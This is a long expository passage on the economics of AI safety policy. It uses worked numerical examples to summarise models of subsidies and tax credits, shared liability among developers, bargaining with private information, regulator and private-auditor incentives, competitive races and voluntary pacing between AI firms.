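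A small credit can get a developer to pay for a measure that is otherwise just too expensive for it. A developer won't pay 10 for a measure that is worth 8 to it, but a 25% credit lowers its cost to 7.5. The government gives up 2.5 in revenue, and the two sides get a measure worth 20. For the original measure, which costs 6, the same credit works as a one-sided sharing rule, because it helps only if the developer gives in. It cuts the expected delay from 7.5 years to 4.7.

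Credits can also pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Suppose a developer already spends 100 a year on safety, and a 25% credit raises this to 110. The government gives up 27.5 to get 10 of additional work. A credit that covered only spending above the previous year's level would cost 2.5, but it would give the developer a reason to spend less this year so it could claim more next year.

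Arbel's reply relies on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but in Arbel's view the credit changed where they spent additional money. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. Arbel sees the same problem of allocation in AI. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, gave the team only 1% to 2%. If safety budgets are that small, little of a credit would be wasted on work that companies already do. The drug approvals are weaker evidence, because counting them doesn't show how many of the drugs companies would have developed without the credit.

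Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. He replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational and could damage their reputation. But he underrates a simpler form of abuse, in which a developer describes more of its research as safety work without changing the research itself. The audits in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal would have to prevent this.

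### The cost of public money

Raising the money for a subsidy also has a cost. If public spending of 1 costs society 1.3, as in the earlier example, the regulator can justify paying at most 9.2 for a benefit of 12. For the measure that costs 14, the developer must then pay at least 4.8, instead of 2. The range of acceptable splits narrows but does not disappear. No split works for a measure that costs more than 17.2, although it may be worth up to 20 to the two sides together.

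Whether a subsidy is worth its cost depends on what would happen without it. The 25% credit for a measure that costs 10 has an extra social cost of 0.75, which is small compared with a joint gain of 10. If the government pays half of a measure that costs 6, the extra cost is 0.9. That is worth paying to end a waiting contest with an expected loss of 6, but not if the developer was about to pay for the measure anyway. Funding the subsidy through a levy on developers would avoid using general taxes, but it would shift part of the cost back to the industry.

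### Rewards and penalties between rivals

Developers can also reward and punish one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds two strategies to the race game, both of which always play safe. A punisher slows down a rival that has just played unsafe, for example by reporting it to the authorities, while a rewarder speeds up a rival that has just played safe, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some of their own speed, so the burden falls on the safe developers and not on the government.

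Penalties work under a wider range of conditions than rewards. They can reduce unsafe play in the middle zone, where developers would earn more if everyone were safe, even when punishing slows the punisher as much as the rival. Rewards improve on ordinary safe play against unsafe rivals only if they speed up the safe developer receiving them more than they slow the one giving them. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, imitation favours ordinary safe players over them only if the disaster risk is above 78%. For rewarders that give up 1.5 in speed to add 3 to a safe rival's, the threshold is 44% under Han and colleagues' formula.

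Even so, rewarders remain rare, because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better. Rewarders are useful mainly as a stage in a cycle in which they replace unsafe developers, ordinary safe developers replace them, and unsafe developers can then replace the ordinary safe ones.

Rewards have the advantage when the risk is low, because strong penalties suppress fast development that benefits the developers and rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the size of the risk is unknown, and that penalties may be better if the risk proves to be high early on. Their measure of welfare leaves out harm to the public, and including it would strengthen the case for penalties.

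### When the savings go into speed

If a developer receives public money for safety work it had already planned, it can spend what it saves on moving faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a model of competition between AI companies, centers on the trade-off between speed and safety. According to a summary by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, resources that go into speed cannot also go into safety.

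*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a race but may also make its system harder to keep safe, and a disaster hurts every developer.

Let S be the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, and let X_s and X_p be the computing power it spends on safety and on performance. In the model,

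S = A X_s^m / P^k, where P = B X_p^n.

P is the level of performance, k measures how much performance makes safety harder, and A, B, m and n are constants. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of safety, S, change by a factor of 2^(m − kn). If m and n are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% when k is 0.5 and fall by 16% when k is 1.5. Cheaper computing power for identical developers therefore raises safety only if k is below m/n.

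A modest discount for a single developer also lowers safety when higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve. A very large discount raises safety, because rivals can barely compete, which lets the favoured developer be careful. This result may not hold if faster progress is valuable in itself, not just as a way to beat rivals.

Subsidizing the more careful developer is also not always best. When that developer is more careful because it expects greater losses from a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find many cases in which subsidizing its rival is safer. Helping the careful developer pressures the rival to cut corners, whereas the careful developer gives up less safety when it falls behind. They found these patterns by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameter values and did not prove that they hold in general.

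The model covers subsidies for computing power, which a developer can use for safety or speed. A subsidy restricted to safety work should do better, because it would also make safety cheaper compared with speed. But if the developer would have done the safety work anyway, the restricted subsidy works much like a general one. Paying only for additional safety work would therefore reduce both the waste and the danger. Jensen and colleagues suggest that later research examine contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety.

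### Shared liability among developers

Developers can share the cost of accidents as well as the cost of preventing them. A large enough catastrophe would cause more damage than any company could pay for, so the responsible company's liability is effectively limited to what it owns, and the victims bear the rest. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes that the other leading AI companies cover the damages that the responsible company cannot pay. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness. The proposal follows the model of American guaranty associations, in which insurers guarantee one another's obligations.

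Suppose three developers can each pay up to 100, and one causes damage of 250. That developer pays 100, and the other two owe the remaining 150, which victims would otherwise have lost. If one of the two counts as twice as risky as the other, they pay 100 and 50. If the damage were 400, the whole industry could pay only 300, and victims would still lose 100. This limit matters for the disasters Friedman has in mind, which he compares with the COVID-19 pandemic, citing an estimate that it cost the United States $16 trillion.

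The rule gives a developer a new incentive by exposing it to the cost of other developers' accidents. It doesn't make the developer's own catastrophe more expensive for it, because it already stands to lose everything it has. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, share safety techniques, and perhaps set up joint insurance, as many large American law firms have done. If this exposure raised the value of a safety measure to the developer from 8 to 11, the developer would be willing to pay 10 for it without public money.

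Whether the rule rewards care depends on how it measures riskiness. Friedman suggests a formula, similar to the one the US deposit insurer uses to charge banks, that could include computing power and revenue from AI products. If the formula used only those two figures, which mostly reflect a company's size, a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one and could not lower its share by becoming safer. To reward care, the formula would also have to include evidence about each company's safety practices.

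## What if the developer knows more than the regulator?

The bargaining formulas above assume that each side knows what the measure is worth to the other, but a developer has a reason to understate its own benefit.

In the running example, suppose the regulator thinks the developer values the measure at 8 with probability 0.7 and at 2 with probability 0.3. Only the developer knows the true value. The regulator makes one demand, and if the developer refuses, nobody takes the measure.

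If the regulator demands the full 6, only a developer with the high value agrees. The regulator gets 12 in 70% of cases and nothing in the rest, which averages 8.4. If it demands 2, the developer always agrees, but the regulator pays the other 4, which leaves it 8. It therefore demands 6, and the bargain fails in 30% of cases, even though agreement in each of them would have created a gain of 8.

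The regulator would lose only 0.4 on average by demanding 2, while the developer's average payoff would rise from 1.4 to 4.2. But the regulator has no reason to count the developer's gain. If the regulator thought the chance of the high value was below two thirds, it would demand 2 and no bargain would fail. Asking the developer how much it values the measure doesn't help, because a developer that values it at 8 saves 4 by claiming to value it at 2.

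The regulator can do better by offering a choice. Suppose a third of the spending buys a third of the safety. The developer can either pay 6 for the full measure or contribute 0.67 to a third of it. A developer with the high value gets 2 either way, so assume it takes the full measure, while one with the low value takes the smaller measure. The regulator's average payoff rises to 9.2, but the developers that care least about safety take only a third of a measure that was worth taking in full.

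A demand for 6 also works only if it is final. After a refusal, the regulator would want to ask for 2 instead. Even a developer with the high value will refuse to pay 6 now if it expects that offer in a year, because paying 2 next year is worth about 5.4 to it today and paying 6 now is worth only 2. The most it will pay today is 2.6. The regulator then gets about 8.2 on average, and three in ten measures start a year late, rather than never starting as they would under a final demand for 6.

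### When no procedure can rescue every deal

In this example, no bargain would fail if a law fixed the developer's share at 2, because both sides know that the measure is worth its cost. The problem is harder when they don't know whether it is.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes the central result on this problem, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. A seller and a buyer each know only how much they themselves value a good, and either might value it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the good more while also giving both sides a reason to be honest, ensuring that neither expects to lose by taking part, and using no outside money.

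For example, suppose a safety measure costs 10 and is worth either 8 or 2 to the developer and either 12 or 6 to the regulator. The measure is worth taking unless both values are low. Each side has a 90% chance of having its high value, and only that side knows which value it has.

A regulator with the high value could claim to have the low one. The measure would still go ahead whenever the developer's value was high, which is 90% of the time, and the regulator would get 6 more from it than a regulator whose value really was low. A regulator with the high value will therefore lie unless it expects to gain at least 5.4 by being honest. The same is true of the developer. Since each side has its high value 90% of the time, the two together must gain an average of 9.7 to be honest, but the worthwhile measures create an average gain of only 8.8. Either an outsider adds the missing 0.9, or the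 two sides give up some measures that were worth taking.

When each side has only two possible values, the result depends on the probabilities. If each high value had a probability of 50%, getting both sides to be honest would cost 3 and the average gain would be 4.5, so a suitable procedure would exist. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to values that can fall anywhere in a range, and it assumes that a side's payoff is its benefit minus the money it pays. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops this assumption and finds natural examples in which efficient trade is possible, even when payoffs depend heavily on private information.

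The theorem also requires that both sides be free to refuse. It therefore doesn't apply when a legislature imposes a mandate, although the legislature still has to find out whether the measure is worth its cost. The theorem matters most for expensive measures whose value is in doubt, and least for cheap measures of obvious value, where a fixed split of the cost is enough.

### When the developer is more optimistic about the risk

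The developer and the regulator may also disagree about how dangerous an AI system is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), models a developer that expects its system to do less harm to the public than society expects. The regulator knows that developers tend to be optimistic, but not how optimistic this one is.

The usual economic remedy for harm to outsiders is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it causes so that the company treats that harm as its own cost. The government can collect the tax after the harm occurs, as with liability, or beforehand, based on the harm it expects.

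Suppose a system would earn 5, and the regulator thinks it has a 10% chance of causing harm of 80. The expected harm is 8, so the system should stay off the market. But a developer that thinks the chance is 5% expects to pay 4 in damages, so it releases the system. If the two agreed about the risk, the same tax would lead the developer to the right decision, as Guerreiro and colleagues prove for their model.

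Charging the 8 in advance would stop this release. But in the model, the right advance tax generally depends on the developer's beliefs. The developer suffers part of the harm itself and underestimates that part too, so the tax has to make up the difference. An optimistic developer also overestimates the value of a trial release, because it expects good results. A regulator that knew the developer's beliefs could correct for both errors. If the regulator has to ask, the developer will claim to be more worried than it is, since the tax is lower for pessimists.

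The model's main addition is the trial release. In the first period, the developer can release the system to a limited number of users, and a larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer releases it to everyone or withdraws it. The best trial size depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from the information to the cost of exposing one more user. For one value of the model's parameters, the best size grows with the square of this ratio until the trial is certain to produce information. Below that limit, a developer that thinks the ratio is twice as high as the regulator does would test on four times as many people as the regulator would choose.

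Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy is to limit the trial to the size the regulator prefers, then approve or forbid full release based on the results. If the initial risk is low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the limit and so chooses the limit. This depends on the assumption that developers are never more cautious than the regulator, since an upper limit can't make a reluctant developer run a larger trial.

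The case against taxes applies mainly to the trial stage. Even when the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs, a tax can produce the right decision on full release if it is zero for systems worth releasing and takes all the revenue from the others. At the trial stage, a single tax rate per user fails because it cannot make developers with different beliefs all choose the right trial size. A tax that takes away the developer's gains unless it chooses the approved number of users would work as well as the limit, but it would effectively be a limit itself.

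If a developer cannot pay more than it earns, taxes on actual harm fail even when both sides agree about the risk, because the developer ignores any damage beyond its revenue. Taxes on expected harm still lead to the right decision on full release, but trials can be too large. The policy of limited trials and approval still works.

Guerreiro and colleagues stress that their developer sincerely disagrees with the regulator but has no better information, and that the trial produces information neither side had. They consider liability a relatively good tool when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides disagree little, and courts can enforce damages, because it makes developers act on what they know. They link this case to the United States, which relies more on liability, and the case where the two sides disagree to Europe, which relies more on bans and supervised testing.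 AI probably has features of both cases. A developer knows its own costs and internal test results better than any agency does, but nobody fully knows how a new model will behave once millions of people use it.

Some developers run limited trials without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026. In their model, an unregulated developer runs a trial if it would suffer enough of the harm itself, but the trial is larger than is best for society. If nobody can reverse a release, the regulator's best policy is to permit or forbid it at the start.

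The developer bears the cost of waiting, because the limit on users reduces its sales during the trial. The model leaves out any fixed cost of running the trial and any cost to the regulator of judging the results. It also assumes the regulator always acts in society's interest.

### Why would a regulator bother to check?

Checking takes staff and expertise, and a regulator that skimps on it may never be found out. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with populations of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. As in the race model, members of each population tend to copy peers that do better. The regulators can be private audit firms with their own profits to consider.

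Let x be the share of users that adopt AI, y the share of developers that are safe, and z the share of regulators that enforce. Safety costs a developer c_P, and an unsafe developer that meets an enforcing regulator loses u. A developer's gain from being safe is

uxz − c_P.

Enforcement costs a regulator c_R, and punishing an unsafe developer costs it a further v. A regulator's gain from enforcing is

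−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

Enforcing the rules always leaves a regulator worse off, because it receives its funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers then ignore the rules however large the penalty is. Users still adopt AI if an unsafe system is somewhat useful to them, but not if it would harm them.

The government could pay regulators a reward w for each unsafe developer they catch. The gain from enforcing becomes

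−c_R + x(1 − y)(w − v).

In one set of simulations, c_R is 0.5 and w exceeds v by 1.5. If everyone uses AI, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. With a penalty of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, being safe is worthwhile only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The result can be a cycle. When enough developers are unsafe, regulators start enforcing and developers become safe. Regulators then have too few offenders to catch, so they stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again. From other starting points, users never adopt AI, and regulators have no reason to act.

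Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users can see which regulators enforce and refuse AI systems overseen by those that don't. A regulator that fails to enforce then loses its funding, b_R, so its gain from enforcing is

b_R x − c_R + x(1 − y)(w − v).

Enforcement can now be worth its cost even when every developer is safe. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, it is worthwhile if more than one in eight users will adopt AI on these terms. If enforcement costs 5, funding of 4 alone is never enough, and enforcement again depends on rewards for catching offenders.

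The simulations, with 100 members in each population, fit these formulas. At a cost of 0.5, discerning users led to safe development and wide adoption at every level of reward. At a cost of 5, there was neither safe development nor wide adoption when unsafe AI harmed users. When unsafe AI was still useful to them, high rewards produced cycles, and discerning users adopted AI less than undiscerning users had. The main simulations compare only these two costs, but the formula suggests that, when rewards are small, the outcome changes at a cost of about 4, the same as the regulator's funding.

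The remedy works only if users can tell good regulators from bad ones, so the public now faces the information problem that the regulator had. It also requires the regulator's funding to rise with adoption. That could be true of an auditor paid for each product, but an agency with a fixed budget from the legislature would lose no funding when users stayed away. Even discerning users have little reason to refuse a system that is useful to them and dangerous to everyone else, so the remedy does little to protect bystanders.

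In this model, users don't decide how closely to watch a system over time. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers, and defines trust as checking the other side less often. It warns that the incentives on both sides can let AI companies shift more and more risk onto their users.

### Paying private regulators

A government can also hire others to check on developers. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must use one of these regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how the government should pay them. It builds on the race between developers described earlier, in which unsafe companies are faster but risk a disaster.

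Each regulator chooses to be thorough or lax. A thorough regulator spends 1 more than a lax one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one never does. A company that is caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to be safe, so they can choose to be safe only under a thorough one.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay regulators. Under a bounty, a regulator is paid only for the unsafe companies it catches. Under a vigilant payment, every regulator is paid, but the government takes the money back from any regulator that misses an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2, the amount in their main simulations.

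| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Adapt to the regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If companies adapt, a thorough regulator working under a bounty catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. It does better by being lax, and the companies are then unsafe. Under vigilant payments, a thorough regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 because the companies are safe, while a lax one has to return the money.

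A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the cost of being thorough even if every company is unsafe, so the simulations alone would not prove that a larger bounty fails. Bova and colleagues reach that conclusion separately, by working backwards from the companies' choice. If companies adapt to a thorough regulator by becoming safe, the regulator never collects the bounty, however large. A bounty above 1.67 would cover the cost of being thorough only as long as companies stayed unsafe under a thorough regulator.

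Alalawi and colleagues' model also has a bounty for catching offenders. In that model, the bounty can produce cycles because developers respond to how regulators behave on average. When developers can see their own regulator's effort in advance, regulators have even less to gain from being thorough.

Bova and colleagues warn that bounties could also lead private regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. A rating system that favoured regulators who caught many violations would have the same effect if good ratings brought in future work.

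A vigilant payment g makes it worthwhile to be thorough when companies adapt if

g > (r_L − r_H)/(1 − p_L²),

where r_L and r_H are the profits of a lax and a thorough regulator before any payment, and p_L is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. The square appears because two companies race, and the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both when both are unsafe. With profits of 0 and −1 and no chance of a catch, the payment has to exceed 1. If a lax regulator caught half of unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33.

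### How much vigilance is worth buying

The derivation of this condition assumes that each side foresees the other's response. In the simulations, 50 regulators and 50 companies learn mostly by imitation, and the results are less clear-cut. Many regulators become thorough in the middle zone of the race, where companies would all earn more if everyone were safe. But some companies become safe under any regulator. Lax regulators then earn 1.2 while thorough ones earn 0.2, so regulators become laxer and unsafe behaviour can return.

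A larger payment reduces this problem but can lead to what Bova and colleagues call overregulation. Above about 2.8, regulators gain from being thorough even when companies will stay unsafe regardless. The regulators then slow companies down without deterring them, including in low-risk races where speed benefits the companies as a group. Averaged over a wide range of risks and speed advantages, welfare in their simulations jumps once the payment passes 1 and can fall if the payment is too high. With their main settings, a detection rate of about 60% works best, because a higher rate deters some risk-taking that benefits the companies.

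The basic measure of welfare counts only the companies' payoffs, as in the original race model. In Bova and colleagues' example based on large language models, the chance of disaster averages about 50% and skipping safety makes development about four times as fast. Private regulators mostly cause overregulation in this example, because at that speed advantage the companies prefer to skip safety whenever the chance of disaster is below 75%.

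The case for regulation becomes much stronger when Bova and colleagues include harm to the public. If the harm is large, for example 20% of society's benefit from having the new AI capability as soon as possible, private regulators improve welfare significantly more. With large enough harm, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates are justified.

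The same issue affects Bova and colleagues' comparison of private regulators with a government that checks companies itself. They assume the government detects 60% of unsafe companies and is always thorough. Unlike private regulators, it eliminates unsafe behaviour in the middle zone. But it also keeps punishing companies when moving fast is in their joint interest, whereas private regulators mostly stop investing when they cannot deter anyone. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer private regulators when the government is unsure of the risk. This argument weakens as more of the harm falls on the public.

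### The government's bill

A vigilant scheme is expensive to run because the government pays most reliably when the scheme works. If thorough regulators deter every violation, the government still pays 1.2 each time, even though there are no violations to catch. A bounty would cost nothing in that situation, which explains its appeal to a treasury, but regulators would then earn nothing for being thorough, so the deterrence wouldn't last.

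The government also has to discover what its regulators miss. This takes some of the expertise that it was trying to buy, and the payment does not include the cost of that expertise. The model assumes that the government finds every failure. If it found only half of them, a lax regulator would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make being thorough worthwhile. If it found only a quarter, the payment would have to exceed 4.

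Bova and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce this cost. AI companies might pay more for a respected regulator if its approval won them customers. If good evaluation needs very expensive equipment and staff, the government might be able to tell thorough regulators from lax ones before hiring them. Private regulators could also enforce the voluntary safety pledges described earlier, which might allow the government to keep its payments low.

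Bova and colleagues leave open whether taxpayers, AI companies or users should pay. Letting each company negotiate its regulator's fee would save public money, but they expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. If the government instead collected a levy from all developers and paid the regulators itself, no company would control what its own regulator earns.

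## How do rival developers and rival governments change the bargain?

Most of the bargaining examples so far have involved one developer and one regulator. A developer with a competitor can also lose customers if it alone pays for safety, and this changes what it will accept.

In the running example, the measure costs 6 and is worth 8 to the developer. Suppose the developer also loses 3 in sales to a rival if it takes the measure and the rival does not. Paying the full cost would then leave it with −1 instead of 2, so it will no longer pay for the whole measure itself. The most it would contribute to an agreement falls from 8 to 5.

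Under Nash's rule, with equal bargaining power and no measure if the talks fail, the developer's payment falls from 1 to −0.5, so the regulator covers the whole cost and pays the developer another 0.5. In effect, taxpayers compensate the developer for customers it loses to its rival. If a rule made both firms take the measure, neither would lose sales to the other. The regulator could again pay 5 for each firm instead of 6.5, assuming it values the measure equally at both firms.

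A developer can therefore sincerely support a rule that it would not follow alone. It can also support a rule because it expects the rule to hurt a smaller competitor more than it hurts the developer.

### When firms want regulation

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

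When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it first, and a catastrophe would cost every firm 100. If one of two firms quits, the other has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the firm that quit expects to lose 30. If it stays, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 32%, but it has an even chance of winning the 10 if no catastrophe happens. It expects to lose 28.6, so it stays. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

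Firms in this position have a selfish reason to want a rule that slows everyone. Bueno de Mesquita likewise concludes that AI executives who call for regulation while investing billions in development may not be motivated only by concern for the public.

A firm in this model can also gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors then slow down too. In the race model described earlier, a developer that promised to be safe ended up with almost nothing. The results differ partly because a disaster in the race model hurt only the unsafe developer, while a catastrophe in this model hurts every firm. Rivals therefore have their own reason to slow down once they are under less pressure.

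Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more resources make AGI safer because the firms spend some of the extra on safety, while above the critical number they make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market and improve it in a crowded one.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would shift much of the cost to the public, because taxpayers would fund the support and customers might pay higher prices with fewer firms competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public AGI project that puts safety first could make private competitors more cautious. For such a project, the government would pay to develop a whole AI system, which probably costs far more than contributing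 to a company's safety tests.

The result about the number of firms is not settled. In an earlier model by one of the three, Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. All the players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. A regulator should be wary of paying for a merger based on either model.

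*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into discounting, the shared risk of disaster and the contest between firms. A rule that firms designed for their joint benefit could remove the contest and deal with the harm they do to one another, but the firms would have no reason to count the harm to the public.

### Launching too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

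Rivals can also affect when a developer releases a system. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each launch an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. A launch reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Private testing is less reliable. The two firms' systems have similar risks, so each can learn about its own system from the other's launch. A firm that launches first gets a larger share of the market.

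An invented example shows how competition can lead both firms to launch too early. Suppose the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with equal probability, and private tests always reveal which. In each of two periods, a safe system earns a firm 4, and an unsafe one costs it 6 in damages. A firm that launches an untested system therefore loses 1 on average in the first period. If only one firm launches early and the systems prove safe, that firm takes 3 of the other's profit in the second period. The table gives the first firm's expected profit, then the second's.

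| | Second firm waits | Second firm launches early |
|---|---|---|
| First firm waits | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| First firm launches early | 2.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

Each firm does better by launching early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. A regulator would have to pay one firm at least 0.5 to make it wait. A rule that made both wait would need no payment and would gain each firm 1. If the early launcher took only 1.5 from its rival, its expected gain would be 0.75, which is less than the loss of 1, so both would wait without a rule.

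This race to the bottom is more likely when the first-mover advantage is stronger. It is also more likely when the firms' systems are more similar, because a firm gains more from being first if its rival's system is also likely to be safe. In some cases, each firm launches early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out".

The opposite problem arises when private tests are unreliable and the systems are very similar. Each firm would then rather let the other launch and learn from what happens. They would earn more in total if both launched early, but only one does, or neither. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms launch too early when the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low and too late when it is higher. If that chance is high enough, they wait whether or not they compete.

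A launch that comes too late to maximize the firms' joint profit may still be right for society. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm the public, it is generally best for society if both firms wait, unless later payoffs matter much more than present ones.

They recommend liability as a first step, but a firm should not always pay for all the harm it causes. The public and the firm should split the harm in the same ratio as consumers' benefits to the firm's profit. If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. A firm that paid for all the harm but received only a quarter of the benefits would be too cautious. The drawback is that victims, or the taxpayers who help them, bear the other three quarters.

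Liability at this level aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but competition can still push each firm to launch early. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making systems less similar. They concede that governments may have few ways to do either, in which case direct risk-based rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

### Slowing down without a government

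Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace AI development raised the question of whether companies could do so without government intervention. Critics of such intervention have warned that it could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down on their own.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum, and sees the other's progress. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits forever.

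At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. When the risk above the threshold is a constant λ, both firms prefer pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm cannot achieve this alone. If it slows down while level with its rival, the rival passes the threshold and exposes both to the risk. A firm that is slightly ahead can prevent the risk for a while by staying at the threshold, but it loses growth of (1 − g)α while its rival catches up. Two firms that each expect the other to race will therefore go on racing unless

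λ > (1 − g)α.

The second limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone still suffers from its rival's progress. Suppose α is 6% a year, β is 3%, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and both firms discount the future at 10%. These invented numbers give limits of 1.5% and 3%.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Possible equilibria, starting level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | The firms race |
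| 1.5% to 3% | The firms race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 3% | The firms pace, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

At a risk of 2.5%, pacing is worth 11.8 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing is worth 10.5 times. The firms may still race, because neither gains by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races earns 1.5% less than one that races from the start.

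In this middle range, a regulator may not have to pay the firms anything, because it only has to convince each that the other will slow down, and a rule that binds both would do that. When the risk is below 1.5%, the firms would lose by pacing, so someone has to bear the cost. At 1%, pacing would cost each firm about 70% of a year's profit. The public might still want them to pace, because a disaster in the model harms only the firms' profits, while a real one could do far more damage. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of the losses to society.

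Pacing can also fail because it starts too late. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms would have to pause for a long time while safety caught up, giving up growth and remaining exposed to the risk. They may then prefer to keep racing. If a regulator spends years negotiating over who pays, voluntary restraint may no longer be possible.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed instead of half, both limits in the example would fall by half. But the model takes the speed of safety research as given, and nobody in it pays for that research. If the research benefits every firm, each has a reason to leave the expense to others, so the public may end up paying. Even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, a racing equilibrium survives when the risk rises steadily with the distance above the threshold.

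### Hidden progress

Real companies can keep new AI systems secret until release. In another version of the model, a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, during which the rival can build a lead. When the risk lies between the two limits, the firms can pace only if this delay is short enough.

With the numbers above, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 10 months if the risk is 1.6% a year and 4.6 years if it is 2%. AI companies' profits change much faster than in this example. If every rate, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, the 4.6-year delay would shrink to less than six months.

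Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting evaluators from an AI-testing organization such as METR work inside the company. An evaluator costs little compared with a slowdown, so a company may be willing to pay for one if it expects its rival to respond. But openness could backfire if two firms discovered they were almost level and each tried harder to pull ahead.

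### How people behave when they are ahead or behind

The theories above disagree about what a firm does when its rival takes risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played a technology company competing with one other participant.

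In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's current choice. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Players also earned points each round, as the table shows.

| The player's choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

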